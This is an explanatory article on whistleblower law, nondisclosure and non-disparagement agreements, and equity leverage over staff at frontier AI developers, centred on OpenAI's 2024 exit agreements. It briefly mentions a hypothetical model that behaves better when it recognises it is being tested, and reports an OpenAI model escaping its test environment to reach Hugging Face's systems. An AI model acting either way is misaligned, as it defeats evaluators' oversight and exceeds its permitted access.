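# Whistleblowing, nondisclosure agreements and legal protection for AI employees

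## What counts as whistleblowing, and what restrains an AI employee from it?

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. In the AI industry, the possible whistleblowers are mostly engineers, researchers and safety testers at frontier AI developers, the companies (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor had requested, that outsiders get most of their information about these companies' practices from the companies themselves. An AI insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of a developer's work, can supply some of the information that the companies don't disclose.

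Other industries rely heavily on whistleblowers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites an estimate that whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light, against 16.5% for internal audits. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, so the guide comes from advocates. The 40% figure may not apply to worries about how a model will behave after release, because fraud is an established crime that usually leaves a paper trail.

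### Whistleblowing and its neighbours

Researchers most often use the definition from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985): current or former members of an organisation disclose its "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to people who may be able to do something about them. On this account, the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and has to persuade someone who has it, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous release is not a whistleblower.

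Ordinary internal dissent is not whistleblowing. Near and Miceli reserve the word for reports of conduct that the employee believes the organisation has no right to engage in, which excludes suggestions for improving legitimate activities. A researcher who argues for two more weeks of testing is making a suggestion. If the company had publicly promised those two weeks and then skipped them, the same complaint would start to look like whistleblowing. Near and Miceli admit that the line is blurry, because whether conduct is illegitimate depends on who is judging it.

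Resigning is not in itself whistleblowing. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "voice", speaking up against a practice, from "exit", leaving because of it, and Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. A researcher who quits in protest, even publicly, has only exited unless they also reveal what went wrong. Activism, unlike whistleblowing, needs no inside knowledge. For example, a former employee who marches for a pause in AI development relies on public information.

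Leaking usually means disclosing information through the press or social media. It can also be whistleblowing, as when an employee sends a reporter a concealed test result, but leaking a product launch date is not. *Leaks, legislation and freedom of speech* (Fasterling and Lewis, 2014) argues that leaking should be a last resort, for problems the organisation has failed to resolve internally, because an uncontrolled release can itself be hazardous.

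Scholars also disagree about whether a complaint made inside the company counts. One narrower definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, requires the release of non-public information outside the normal channels as a moral protest. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* treats "internal reporting" as a separate term, but notes that the great majority of employees who speak up do so to someone inside the company. Near and Miceli include internal complaints because a report to anyone shows that somebody knows of the wrongdoing and intends to stop it. The broader definition is more useful for studying retaliation (dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm imposed because someone raised a concern), since employers can punish internal complaints too. An Australian Senate committee, quoted in *Leaks, legislation and freedom of speech*, decided in 1994 that the definition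 mattered less than the conditions under which people who disclose wrongdoing deserve protection.

### Who might hear the concern

An AI insider can take a concern to a range of people, starting with immediate colleagues. A manager can often fix a problem fastest, but may have made the decision in question. The board of directors can overrule management if the concern reaches them. Ganz and Koch recommend an anonymous internal channel controlled by the board and independent of the executives and the company's lawyers.

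Employees who report outside the company usually go first to a regulator or a law enforcement office. In September 2026 New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Such an office can investigate, though Ganz and Koch warn that it needs technical experts to understand the reports. Employees can turn next to legislators, who can hold hearings and change the law, but a single legislator cannot order a company to delay a release.

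A journalist has no official powers and can offer only publicity, perhaps with the source's name withheld. The last audience is the public, which an insider can reach directly with a post or an open letter. Legal protection tends to be weaker for disclosures to the press or public than for reports made internally or to the government. California's general whistleblower statute, for instance, covers reports to a government agency or within the company. International good practice extends protection to public disclosure where the danger is urgent or grave, or where wrongdoing has gone unaddressed for a long time. But Ganz and Koch advise against adding this protection to American AI bills because they consider it unprecedented in the United States.

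### The contracts

Most American private-sector employees work "at will", which means that either side may end the job at any time and the employer needs no reason. But the employer may not fire someone for a reason the law forbids, such as making a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids the employer to punish an employee for making. An employee who claims to have been fired in retaliation therefore has to show both that the report was protected and that it led to the dismissal.

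A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing specified information, such as trade secrets. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. Suppose a former employee writes, "Going by the dates in its own press releases, my old company tested its last model for nine days, which I call reckless." This breaches a non-disparagement clause but not an NDA, because it reveals no secret. People often treat the two as the same thing, and *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, uses "NDA" as shorthand for both.

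The NDA is typically part of the hiring paperwork. Departing employees may be asked to sign a separation agreement, in which they usually give up legal claims in return for money or benefits. The company can include a non-disparagement clause in this agreement, as OpenAI did in the exit terms that became public in 2024.

Equity gives employees more money to lose by refusing. Vested equity is company stock or similar units that an employee has already earned. Unvested equity depends on staying, so someone who resigns or loses the job normally forfeits it. Vested equity should be safe unless the contract allows a clawback, which lets the company take back pay or equity already earned. The sums are large. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity.

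Under the principle of freedom of contract, American courts generally let competent adults sign away whatever rights they like, unless the agreement violates an important public policy. Judges have sometimes refused to enforce NDAs against genuine whistleblowers on that ground. But an employee cannot know in advance how a judge will rule. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written in 2025 by the legal research group LawAI, points out that an NDA can deter people even when a court might refuse to enforce it. The specialists GAO interviewed also expected courts to reject many broadly worded NDAs, but thought that employees who do not know this would stay silent. An employee who wants to find out has to pay a lawyer to read the contract.

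Some NDA terms also affect people who are willing to talk to investigators. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told GAO that some NDAs require signatories to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. A company under investigation then has time to prepare its answers. Staff might also hold back from outside reviewers whom the company itself has invited. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists worry about breaching confidentiality agreements among the possible reasons.

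### Dangerous but legal

A contract restrains an employee less if the law overrides it, but most whistleblower law protects reports of broken laws, and many of the dangers AI insiders fear involve no violation. No single federal statute covers private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has protected particular groups, such as railway and food workers, and the states have added their own rules, but OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes existing protections as generally limited to employees who report violations of law. The academic definition of whistleblowing covers "illegal, immoral or illegitimate" conduct, but legislators have mostly protected reports of the illegal kind.

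In a hypothetical case, Lena tests models for a frontier AI developer in California. The latest model passes its safety tests, but she finds signs that it recognises when it is being tested and behaves better as a result. She thinks it is unsafe to release and says so in a memo to her manager, who disagrees and keeps the launch date. Lena writes to the state attorney general, and the company dismisses her.

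Under California's general statute, a court would ask Lena which law she thought the company was breaking, and she has no good answer. Whistleblower laws commonly use a "reasonable belief" test, which protects a mistaken report if there were fair grounds for it. Ganz and Koch would base the test on what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed in the same circumstances. Lena would be protected if she had been wrong about a violation, but she never alleged one. She could try arguing that her dismissal violated public policy, a claim that judges in many states allow. LawAI objects to relying on such claims because the outcome is hard to predict, even with a lawyer's help.

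Much more serious facts would not have changed the answer under that statute. LawAI imagines a tester who finds that a model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and whose company releases it anyway. The general statute would not apply unless the release broke some law or regulation. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in June 2025 that a company's breach of its own safety policy might not have been enough either. California's SB 53, passed later that year, extends some protection to reports of catastrophic risks, but Lena's evidence may not show a risk that large.

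A real incident raises the same problem. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

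The usual proposal for closing the gap is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Federal employees and workers in a few states already have this protection. How well it would suit AI is disputed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that an employee may struggle to prove that a danger meets the threshold, because experts disagree about the risks of powerful AI and it is hard to predict what form a harm will take or when it will come. The paper points to a proposal that would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are more confident in the existing phrase, replying that courts have worked with it for decades without requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

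Both sides have a point, and much probably depends on how specific the evidence is. The bioweapons tester has a reproducible result from a named model. Lena can also name a model, but she has only a suspicion about what her own tests failed to measure. A colleague who sincerely believes that the whole race to build more powerful systems will end badly has nothing that a judge would readily call specific.

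Lena's job title could hurt her too. The company pays her to find faults, so it may argue that her memo was ordinary work and not whistleblowing. Lawyers call statements made as part of a job "duty speech", and Ganz and Koch report that states protect it inconsistently. Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing, however, expressly includes people whose role requires them to report wrongdoing. Their example is a Defense Department auditor who said he was transferred against his will after reporting a contractor's prices for aircraft parts.

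### Why companies need some secrecy

Some confidentiality rules serve a legitimate purpose, such as protecting trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. For a frontier AI developer, the most valuable examples include training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a rival could obtain these secrets by hiring away one well-placed employee, and companies would have less reason to fund research.

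Security is a stronger argument, because the public shares the developer's interest in it. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's controls, and a detailed public account of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour more openness, still want people to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and give advance notice to those who can fix them.

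Companies also need their employees to be able to argue candidly. A safety team works better if its members can write down tentative fears and worst cases, and they will write down fewer if they expect the press to publish them. Confidentiality alone does not ensure candor, though, because members who fear punishment for disagreeing will also hold back.

Secrecy can also hide harm. In the law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argues that ownership claims shield algorithms from scrutiny and proposes whistleblower protection as a counterweight. The need to protect trade secrets and security supports an NDA much better than it supports a non-disparagement clause. Criticism drawn from press releases reveals no secrets to a thief or a competitor, so a clause that bars it protects the company's reputation.

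A confidential report to a government office that can keep secrets would address most of the companies' concerns, and LawAI suggests limiting protection to such reports if developers are worried about their trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Lena suspects no violation, so she could not rely on this immunity.

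## What did OpenAI's exit agreements require, and how were they withdrawn?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars. The contract also barred people from revealing its terms, so few outsiders knew about it before 17 May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described it in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), an article for the news site Vox. Vox published the documents five days later.

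### What the documents required

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which entitle the holder to a share of future profits. Employees held their units in Aestas Management Company, which held an interest in a second company, Aestas, LLC. Each company had its own agreement. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governs the second company, but its terms on departing members also apply to employees who held units through the first. Section 7.5(c) gave anyone who left 60 days to deliver a "general release of claims" in a form the company found acceptable. Such a release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened before the departure. Without one, the person's units fell to zero, including the vested ones.

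The release that OpenAI sent went much further. The exit papers from OpenAI (2024) that Vox published consist of a short letter, which repeats the 60-day condition, and a "General Release" with 25 clauses. Under clause 14, the employee promises not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause makes no exception for true statements or for criticism based on public facts. It also has no end date, which is why Piper called the ban lifelong.

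Clause 10 allowed the employee to discuss the terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and made the employee liable if any of them told someone else. If the employee breached the agreement, Clause 11 allowed OpenAI to claim damages and legal fees and to take back the units. An employee who signed could therefore still lose their equity years later over a critical article.

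Employees who signed also gave up existing legal claims against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. Clause 5 still let them give information to state and federal agencies, but they had to give up any money an agency might recover for them. That term became part of a later complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The contract had no similar exception for speaking to journalists, members of Congress or the public. If a court or agency ordered former employees to speak, they had to notify OpenAI's HR department promptly, which is the kind of advance warning that Federal Trade Commission officials described to GAO.

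Section 7.5(d) of the holding company's papers also let OpenAI reduce a member's vested equity to zero, but only if it removed the member on one of three grounds, which did not include the end of the member's employment. Vox described this power more broadly, reporting that the company could use it against anyone it dismissed. Two of the grounds were technical, but the third covered anyone whose continued membership the company judged in good faith to be "materially adverse" to its interests. A lawyer could try to stretch that to cover a persistent critic. The company could also buy out former employees at fair market value at any time, and it decided who could sell units in a tender offer.

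### One resignation, day by day

The dates in the published papers are blacked out, so this hypothetical example uses invented ones. Omar, a researcher, received his units on 1 March 2022 and resigns effective 1 March 2024. Under the standard schedule, a quarter of his units vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years, so he has earned half. He loses the other half by leaving, as he expected.

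On his last day he receives the letter, which says he must sign a release within 60 days, by 30 April, to keep the half he has earned. Under clause 24, the enclosed release is void unless he signs it within seven days, by 8 March. He has not seen its non-disparagement clause before.

According to emails obtained by Vox, an OpenAI representative told one departing employee that the release had to be signed within seven days. Another employee, who had asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

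Omar would not have lost anything just by missing the seven-day deadline, because the holding company's agreement, which contained the power to cancel his units, gave him until 30 April. But he needed a release that the company would accept, and if OpenAI declined to send a new copy or to consider a draft from his own lawyer, he would have nothing to deliver by that date. He could only have worked this out by comparing two long legal documents in his first week out of a job.

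According to Vox, most former employees gave in. One who hired a lawyer received a second set of papers, in which OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his units but warned that he would not be able to sell them.

If Omar signs on 8 March, he keeps his units but cannot explain his silence to anyone outside his family and advisers. He cannot tell a friend who is considering a job at OpenAI about the contract. If he publishes an essay criticizing OpenAI in 2030, the company can take him to private arbitration in San Francisco.

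### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He quit in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. In a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, he said he had told his team he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He did not yet know what he would want to say in public, but he wanted to remain free to criticise the company later.

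Accounts differ on how much money Kokotajlo put at risk. He told the Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, and in online comments that spring he put it at 85% or more of his family's net worth. These figures imply that the family had about $2 million in all and would have been left with $300,000 or less. TIME reports the equity alone as approximately $2 million. The difference may come from rounding or a different valuation date, since units in a private company have no daily market price.

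OpenAI never cancelled Kokotajlo's units, although he expected to give up this money and people often say that he did. His Wikipedia biography, *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, records that by May 2024 he had confirmed that he still had them. Even after his refusal, he was not free to say anything he liked, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied.

### What Altman knew

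Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on 18 May in response that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known "this was happening" and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" in the job. He added that his team had already spent about a month fixing the paperwork.

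The first claim has held up, in that nobody has produced a case in which OpenAI took back vested units, and Kokotajlo, an obvious target, kept his. But the threat could work without being carried out, because employees who signed to protect their equity had no way of knowing whether OpenAI would cancel it if they refused.

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to judge. His signature appears three times on the signature page of the holding company's agreement, and Gizmodo took the leaked documents to suggest that he did know. But Section 7.5(c) is on page 51 of a dense agreement, which a chief executive may sign on his lawyers' advice without reading every page. The section also mentions only a release of claims, not a ban on criticism. The signatures prove that Altman approved the power to cancel vested units, but not that he knew his staff were using it to obtain non-disparagement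 promises.

Jason Kwon could much less plausibly claim ignorance, because as general counsel he had signed the exit letter, which contains the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. By May 2024 he was chief strategy officer, and in a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he wrote that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

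In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and how far he was involved. According to Futurism, Markov was referring to a company-wide meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, shortly before Vox published the signed documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May.

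Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he kept a large part of his savings in OpenAI equity and stood to lose money if Musk won. That financial stake makes him a more credible witness to what Altman told staff, but his reported account of what Altman knew seems to rest on the same signatures everyone else had seen. The judge declined to accept the brief because its factual assertions did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

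### The release and its exceptions

Altman first offered to handle cases one by one, saying that former employees who were worried about an old agreement could contact him. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees as a group. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the central assurance, that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement. The company also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. Andrew Carr, who had left in 2021, posted the full memo on X, according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*.

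Former employees received different releases, according to emails they compared in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong. Some were told that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. One person who had worked there in 2017, before staff held equity, was released only from the non-disparagement clause and a non-solicitation clause, which typically bars poaching staff or business contacts. For people with this narrower release, the rest of the contract remained in place, including the waiver of legal claims.

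OpenAI made one explicit exception: it kept mutual non-disparagement clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. In the same comments, Piper wrote that the people with such clauses included Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had once worked at OpenAI. The exception seems to have covered few people, but they were among the company's best-informed potential critics.

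The post expressed doubt that the release had reached most people. It estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed, and identified only five who had publicly reported being released. Piper disagreed. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the memo, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. She wrote that people who signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking HR.

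Piper's evidence is better than the count of public statements, partly because the secrecy clause distorted that count. One former employee wanted to announce the release but realised that doing so would reveal the agreement's existence, which was still secret, and so stayed quiet until HR gave permission.

The emails may also not have been legally binding. Clause 19 of the release allows changes only in a writing signed by both parties, and an email from HR may not qualify. A signatory who later worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed this out in the comments. A court would probably hold OpenAI to a written assurance that people had relied on, but they would have to go to court or arbitration to find out. OpenAI's public statement also announced no change to section 7.5(c) of the holding company's agreement. The company had promised not to use its power to cancel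 vested units, but it had not given up that power.

The memo left in place the confidentiality agreements employees signed when they were hired, so former employees still could not reveal unpublished test results. OpenAI has since rewritten its policies on both kinds of restriction.

### Could OpenAI have enforced the terms?

OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on whether they were valid. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", but that does not establish that the terms were void.

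The contract's weakest point was what it gave the employee in return. A promise is normally binding only if the other side gives something of value for it, which lawyers call consideration. Clause 1 of the release lists only one benefit, the right to keep units that had already vested. Omar had earned those units by working for two years, so OpenAI appeared to be offering him something he already owned.

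OpenAI could have replied that the units were never unconditionally his. The exit letter cites a term in his original grant agreement that required a release on departure, so by signing he would keep something he would otherwise lose. This is a decent argument for the release of legal claims, but a much weaker one for the ban on criticism. Section 7.5(c) describes a release covering matters "up to and including" the date of departure, whereas the non-disparagement clause restricts what he says for the rest of his life. OpenAI would have had to argue that its right to approve the form of the release allowed it to add new duties.

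A mutual clause would be easier to defend because the company also makes a promise, which counts as something in return even if it is worth far less than what the employee gives up. This may help explain why OpenAI treated mutual clauses differently in the memo.

Employees could also have objected that the terms were a surprise. The onboarding papers mentioned a general release, which a careful reader would have taken to mean a waiver of claims. Employees saw the lifelong restrictions only when they left, by which time their equity depended on accepting them. OpenAI's lawyers had written the agreement to counter some of these objections. Signatories declared that they were signing voluntarily and without duress, and agreed that an arbitrator should not read the text strictly against either side. The second provision was an attempt to stop the arbitrator from resolving unclear terms against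 OpenAI because it wrote them, as judges often do.

California law governed the release, and parts of it favoured the employee:

- Under section 1542 of the Civil Code, a general release does not cover claims that the person did not know about when signing. OpenAI's contract made employees waive this protection, as the section allows people to do and as many settlements require.
- The Labor Code forbids employers to make people sign away a claim to wages that are due before paying those wages. Omar could have relied on this if a judge agreed that vested profit units were wages, which is uncertain.
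- Section 12964.5 of the Government Code limits the use of separation agreements to stop people disclosing workplace conduct that they have reason to believe is unlawful. It would help someone reporting harassment. It would do little for Lena, the tester whose employer was about to release a model that was dangerous but legal.

Federal labour law offered another argument against the agreements. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise, ruled against separation agreements with broad non-disparagement and secrecy terms. But OpenAI's contract expressly exempted activity protected by that law, and warning the public about a dangerous model may not count as protected activity.

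OpenAI would probably have struggled to cancel someone's vested units for refusing the non-disparagement clause. It seems to have had a better chance of enforcing the waiver of legal claims. The METR signatory had received similar legal advice, that the agreement as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable and that a strict reading of the non-disparagement clause was even less likely to be.

Few people would have wanted to test this. The contract required disputes to go to an arbitrator, with the arbitrator's fees split equally and the loser paying the winner's legal fees. Omar would have risked having to pay OpenAI's legal fees, and possibly losing his units, in a dispute with a company that investors valued at $86 billion in February 2024.

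The METR signatory thought the agreement had probably influenced them because they wanted to be known for keeping their agreements, so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. They said that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that it had not occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity.

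## How does company stock give an AI developer leverage over what staff say?

OpenAI promised in May 2024 not to cancel vested equity. That August, Altman wrote that the company had "voided" the provisions that gave it the right to do so, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). An employee who speaks out can still lose money if the company dismisses them before the rest of their stock vests or refuses to let them sell the stock they already have. Their warning may also push down the stock's price.

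### Why private stock is hard to turn into money

Shareholders in a listed company can sell their stock on the open market within minutes. OpenAI's staff have no such market, and Anthropic's had none until November 2026. Private companies usually reserve the right to approve a sale to an outsider, or to buy the stock first. Some employees arrange private deals anyway, but company-run sales are the main way to cash out before a listing, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

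These company-run sales are called tender offers. According to Allocations' *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*, the company decides who can sell, how much, at what price and to whom. It also controls the timing. OpenAI completed a sale in February 2024 that it had planned for 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Employees counting on that money, for example to buy a house, had to wait.

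Employees may owe tax on stock they cannot sell. 金融界 notes that the longer a company delays listing, the more likely its employees' options and restricted stock are to cause them tax and cash-flow problems. An employee who misses a tender offer could then have to borrow to pay the tax.

### Profit participation units

OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units. Unlike a share, which is part-ownership of the company, each unit was a claim on OpenAI's future profits up to a cap, as Sacra's *Fundraising Fuels OpenAI Employee Upside* explains.

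Profit participation units had some advantages for staff. Holders of stock options have to pay to exercise them, which converts them into shares. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide by the wealth manager Aspiriant, says that holders of profit participation units had nothing to exercise and typically paid capital gains tax when they sold. Many newer grants are restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later, and holders may owe ordinary income tax on them when a sale or listing turns them into money.

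OpenAI had no profits to share, so in practice a unit was worth whatever new investors would pay. Sacra argues that this tied employees' pay to Altman's success at raising money. In its view, this helps explain why the November 2023 crisis ended quickly after the board dismissed Altman and most of the staff demanded his return. Employees may also have had other reasons to back him, but they did have money at stake because the tender offer planned for that year had not yet closed.

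### Four ways to lose money by speaking out

A dismissed employee forfeits any unvested stock. At Anthropic nothing vests for the first six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety after four months and told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left with none of his stock. Technology companies also commonly make new grants every year or so, each with its own vesting schedule, so even a long-serving employee usually has some unvested stock. The company's ordinary power to dismiss staff is enough to give it this leverage, without any special contract term.

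**Vested stock.** The company can cancel it only if a contract allows a clawback, as OpenAI's did.

A company can exclude an employee from a tender offer, so that the employee keeps the stock but can't sell it. OpenAI made this threat as a fallback to a former employee who hired a lawyer in 2024. Exclusion is hard to challenge because the company has taken nothing away, and the employee may have no contractual right to take part in a sale.

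A credible warning about a dangerous model could lower the share price by scaring off investors or customers. The employee who gave it would then lose money even if the company behaved impeccably, and so would their colleagues. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity when it listed, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). If one employee's warning lowered the price by 1%, the staff would lose about $2.3 billion between them, and some would probably resent it.

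A ban on clawbacks protects only vested stock. In July 2024, five US senators used the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office to ask the company to give up any other terms it could use to penalise critics, such as the power to exclude people from tender offers. OpenAI replied that it would not cancel vested equity, which did not answer the question about tender offers.

### A worked example

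Suppose Nadia, an engineer at a private AI developer, has $2 million of vested stock and $1.5 million of unvested stock, valued at the last tender offer price. She is deciding whether to publish a warning about the company's next model. All figures here are invented and leave out salary and tax.

If Nadia stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the company will dismiss her for some unrelated reason before any more stock vests. If she speaks out, the chance of dismissal rises to 40%, and there is also a 30% chance that the company will keep her out of future tender offers. The company has banned clawbacks, so she would still own her vested stock. But she might wait years for a listing that never comes, so she values unsellable stock at half its price. She also expects her warning to lower the stock's price by 5%.

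| | Stays silent | Speaks out |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested stock | 95% × $1.5m = $1.425m | 60% × $1.5m = $0.9m |
| Vested stock | $2m | (70% × $2m) + (30% × $1m) = $1.7m |
| Total before any fall in price | $3.425m | $2.6m |
| Total after any fall in price | $3.425m | $2.47m |

Speaking out costs Nadia $955,000 on average. The extra risk of dismissal accounts for $525,000 of this, the risk of exclusion for $300,000 and the fall in price for $130,000.

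If the company had not banned clawbacks, and there were also a 20% chance of it cancelling all her vested stock, the expected value of that stock would fall from $1.7 million to $1.3 million. The total cost of speaking out would rise to $1,335,000. On these numbers, the ban removes a little over a quarter of the financial deterrent.

The result depends most on how likely Nadia is to be dismissed. If speaking out raised that chance only from 5% to 10%, she would expect to lose $75,000 of unvested stock instead of $525,000. Legal protection against retaliation could therefore be worth more to her than a ban on clawbacks, if she trusts it. A rival developer might also hire her and replace the lost stock with a new grant, although it might hesitate to hire someone known for criticising her last employer.

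Averages understate the risk for someone whose savings are mostly in one company's stock. If dismissal and exclusion were independent, there would be a 12% chance of both, which would leave Nadia with no salary and only stock she could not sell. They probably aren't independent, since a company angry enough to dismiss her would also be more likely to exclude her.

### How the rules have changed since 2024

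Goldman (2024) reports in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that OpenAI's early tender offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who had joined competitors. In June 2024, a month after the exit agreements became public, the company told staff that current and former employees would be able to participate equally.

The next sale treated former employees more fairly, but still not equally. In December 2024 about 400 people who had received their stock more than two years earlier could each sell up to $10 million of it to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion of stock, but the eligible holdings came to $2 billion. If too many people wanted to sell, current employees would go first, and OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million each. Former employees, who are often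 the freest to criticise the company, would have borne all of any shortfall.

In October 2025 OpenAI raised the cap on share sales to $30 million a person, and about 75 people reached it, according to Particle's *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. Those 75 would have received about a third of the $6.6 billion. The two-year wait still applied to people who joined after the release of ChatGPT. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees, 金融界 reports, instead of bringing in outside investors as before.

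OpenAI also controls whether employees may give their stock away. It eventually let former as well as current staff donate eligible shares to charity, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

None of the eligibility rules in these reports depends on what a person has said about the company. But OpenAI sets the terms of each sale separately, and selling shares in one does not guarantee a place in the next.

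Exclusion from share sales matters less to employees who already have plenty of cash or would rather keep their stock. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* notes that employees reportedly sold less than investors wanted to buy in Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer because many chose to keep their shares. The threat is strongest against recent hires, who have had no chance to sell.

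### What Anthropic's public offering changes

According to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its staff can now sell their stock to anyone on the exchange at the market price, once it has vested and its lock-up has ended. A lock-up is an agreement by existing holders not to sell for a set period after a listing, so that heavy selling doesn't depress the price.

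Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. On the first day of trading, its current and former employees and consultants, and its non-founder directors and officers, could sell up to 315 million shares, according to the prospectus as reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, but the company capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked-up securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

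Up to 303 million more shares become eligible for sale on each of 15 December and 5 January, then up to 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, and the rest come in batches over about a year. These later totals include shares held by outside investors and business partners, so they don't show how much staff can sell.

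The schedule gives Anthropic much less power over individual critics than a tender offer would. A public document set the first dates before trading began, and former employees could sell on the first day too. After the lock-up, the company no longer chooses the buyers or sets the price.

If Nadia's employer went public and she sold all her vested stock before speaking out, the cost of her warning would fall from $955,000 to $570,000. Nearly all of the remaining $570,000 would be unvested stock, which a listing does not protect. Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, a law firm's template for part of the prospectus a company issues when it goes public, notes that shares from employee stock plans remain subject to vesting restrictions.

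But Nadia might not be allowed to sell first. Insider-trading law forbids employees from selling stock based on important information that the public doesn't have. If her warning rested on an undisclosed test result that would move the share price, she might have to keep her stock until the result came out and bear the loss along with other shareholders. Speaking out would then cost her $670,000. An employee whose criticism drew only on public facts would not have this problem.

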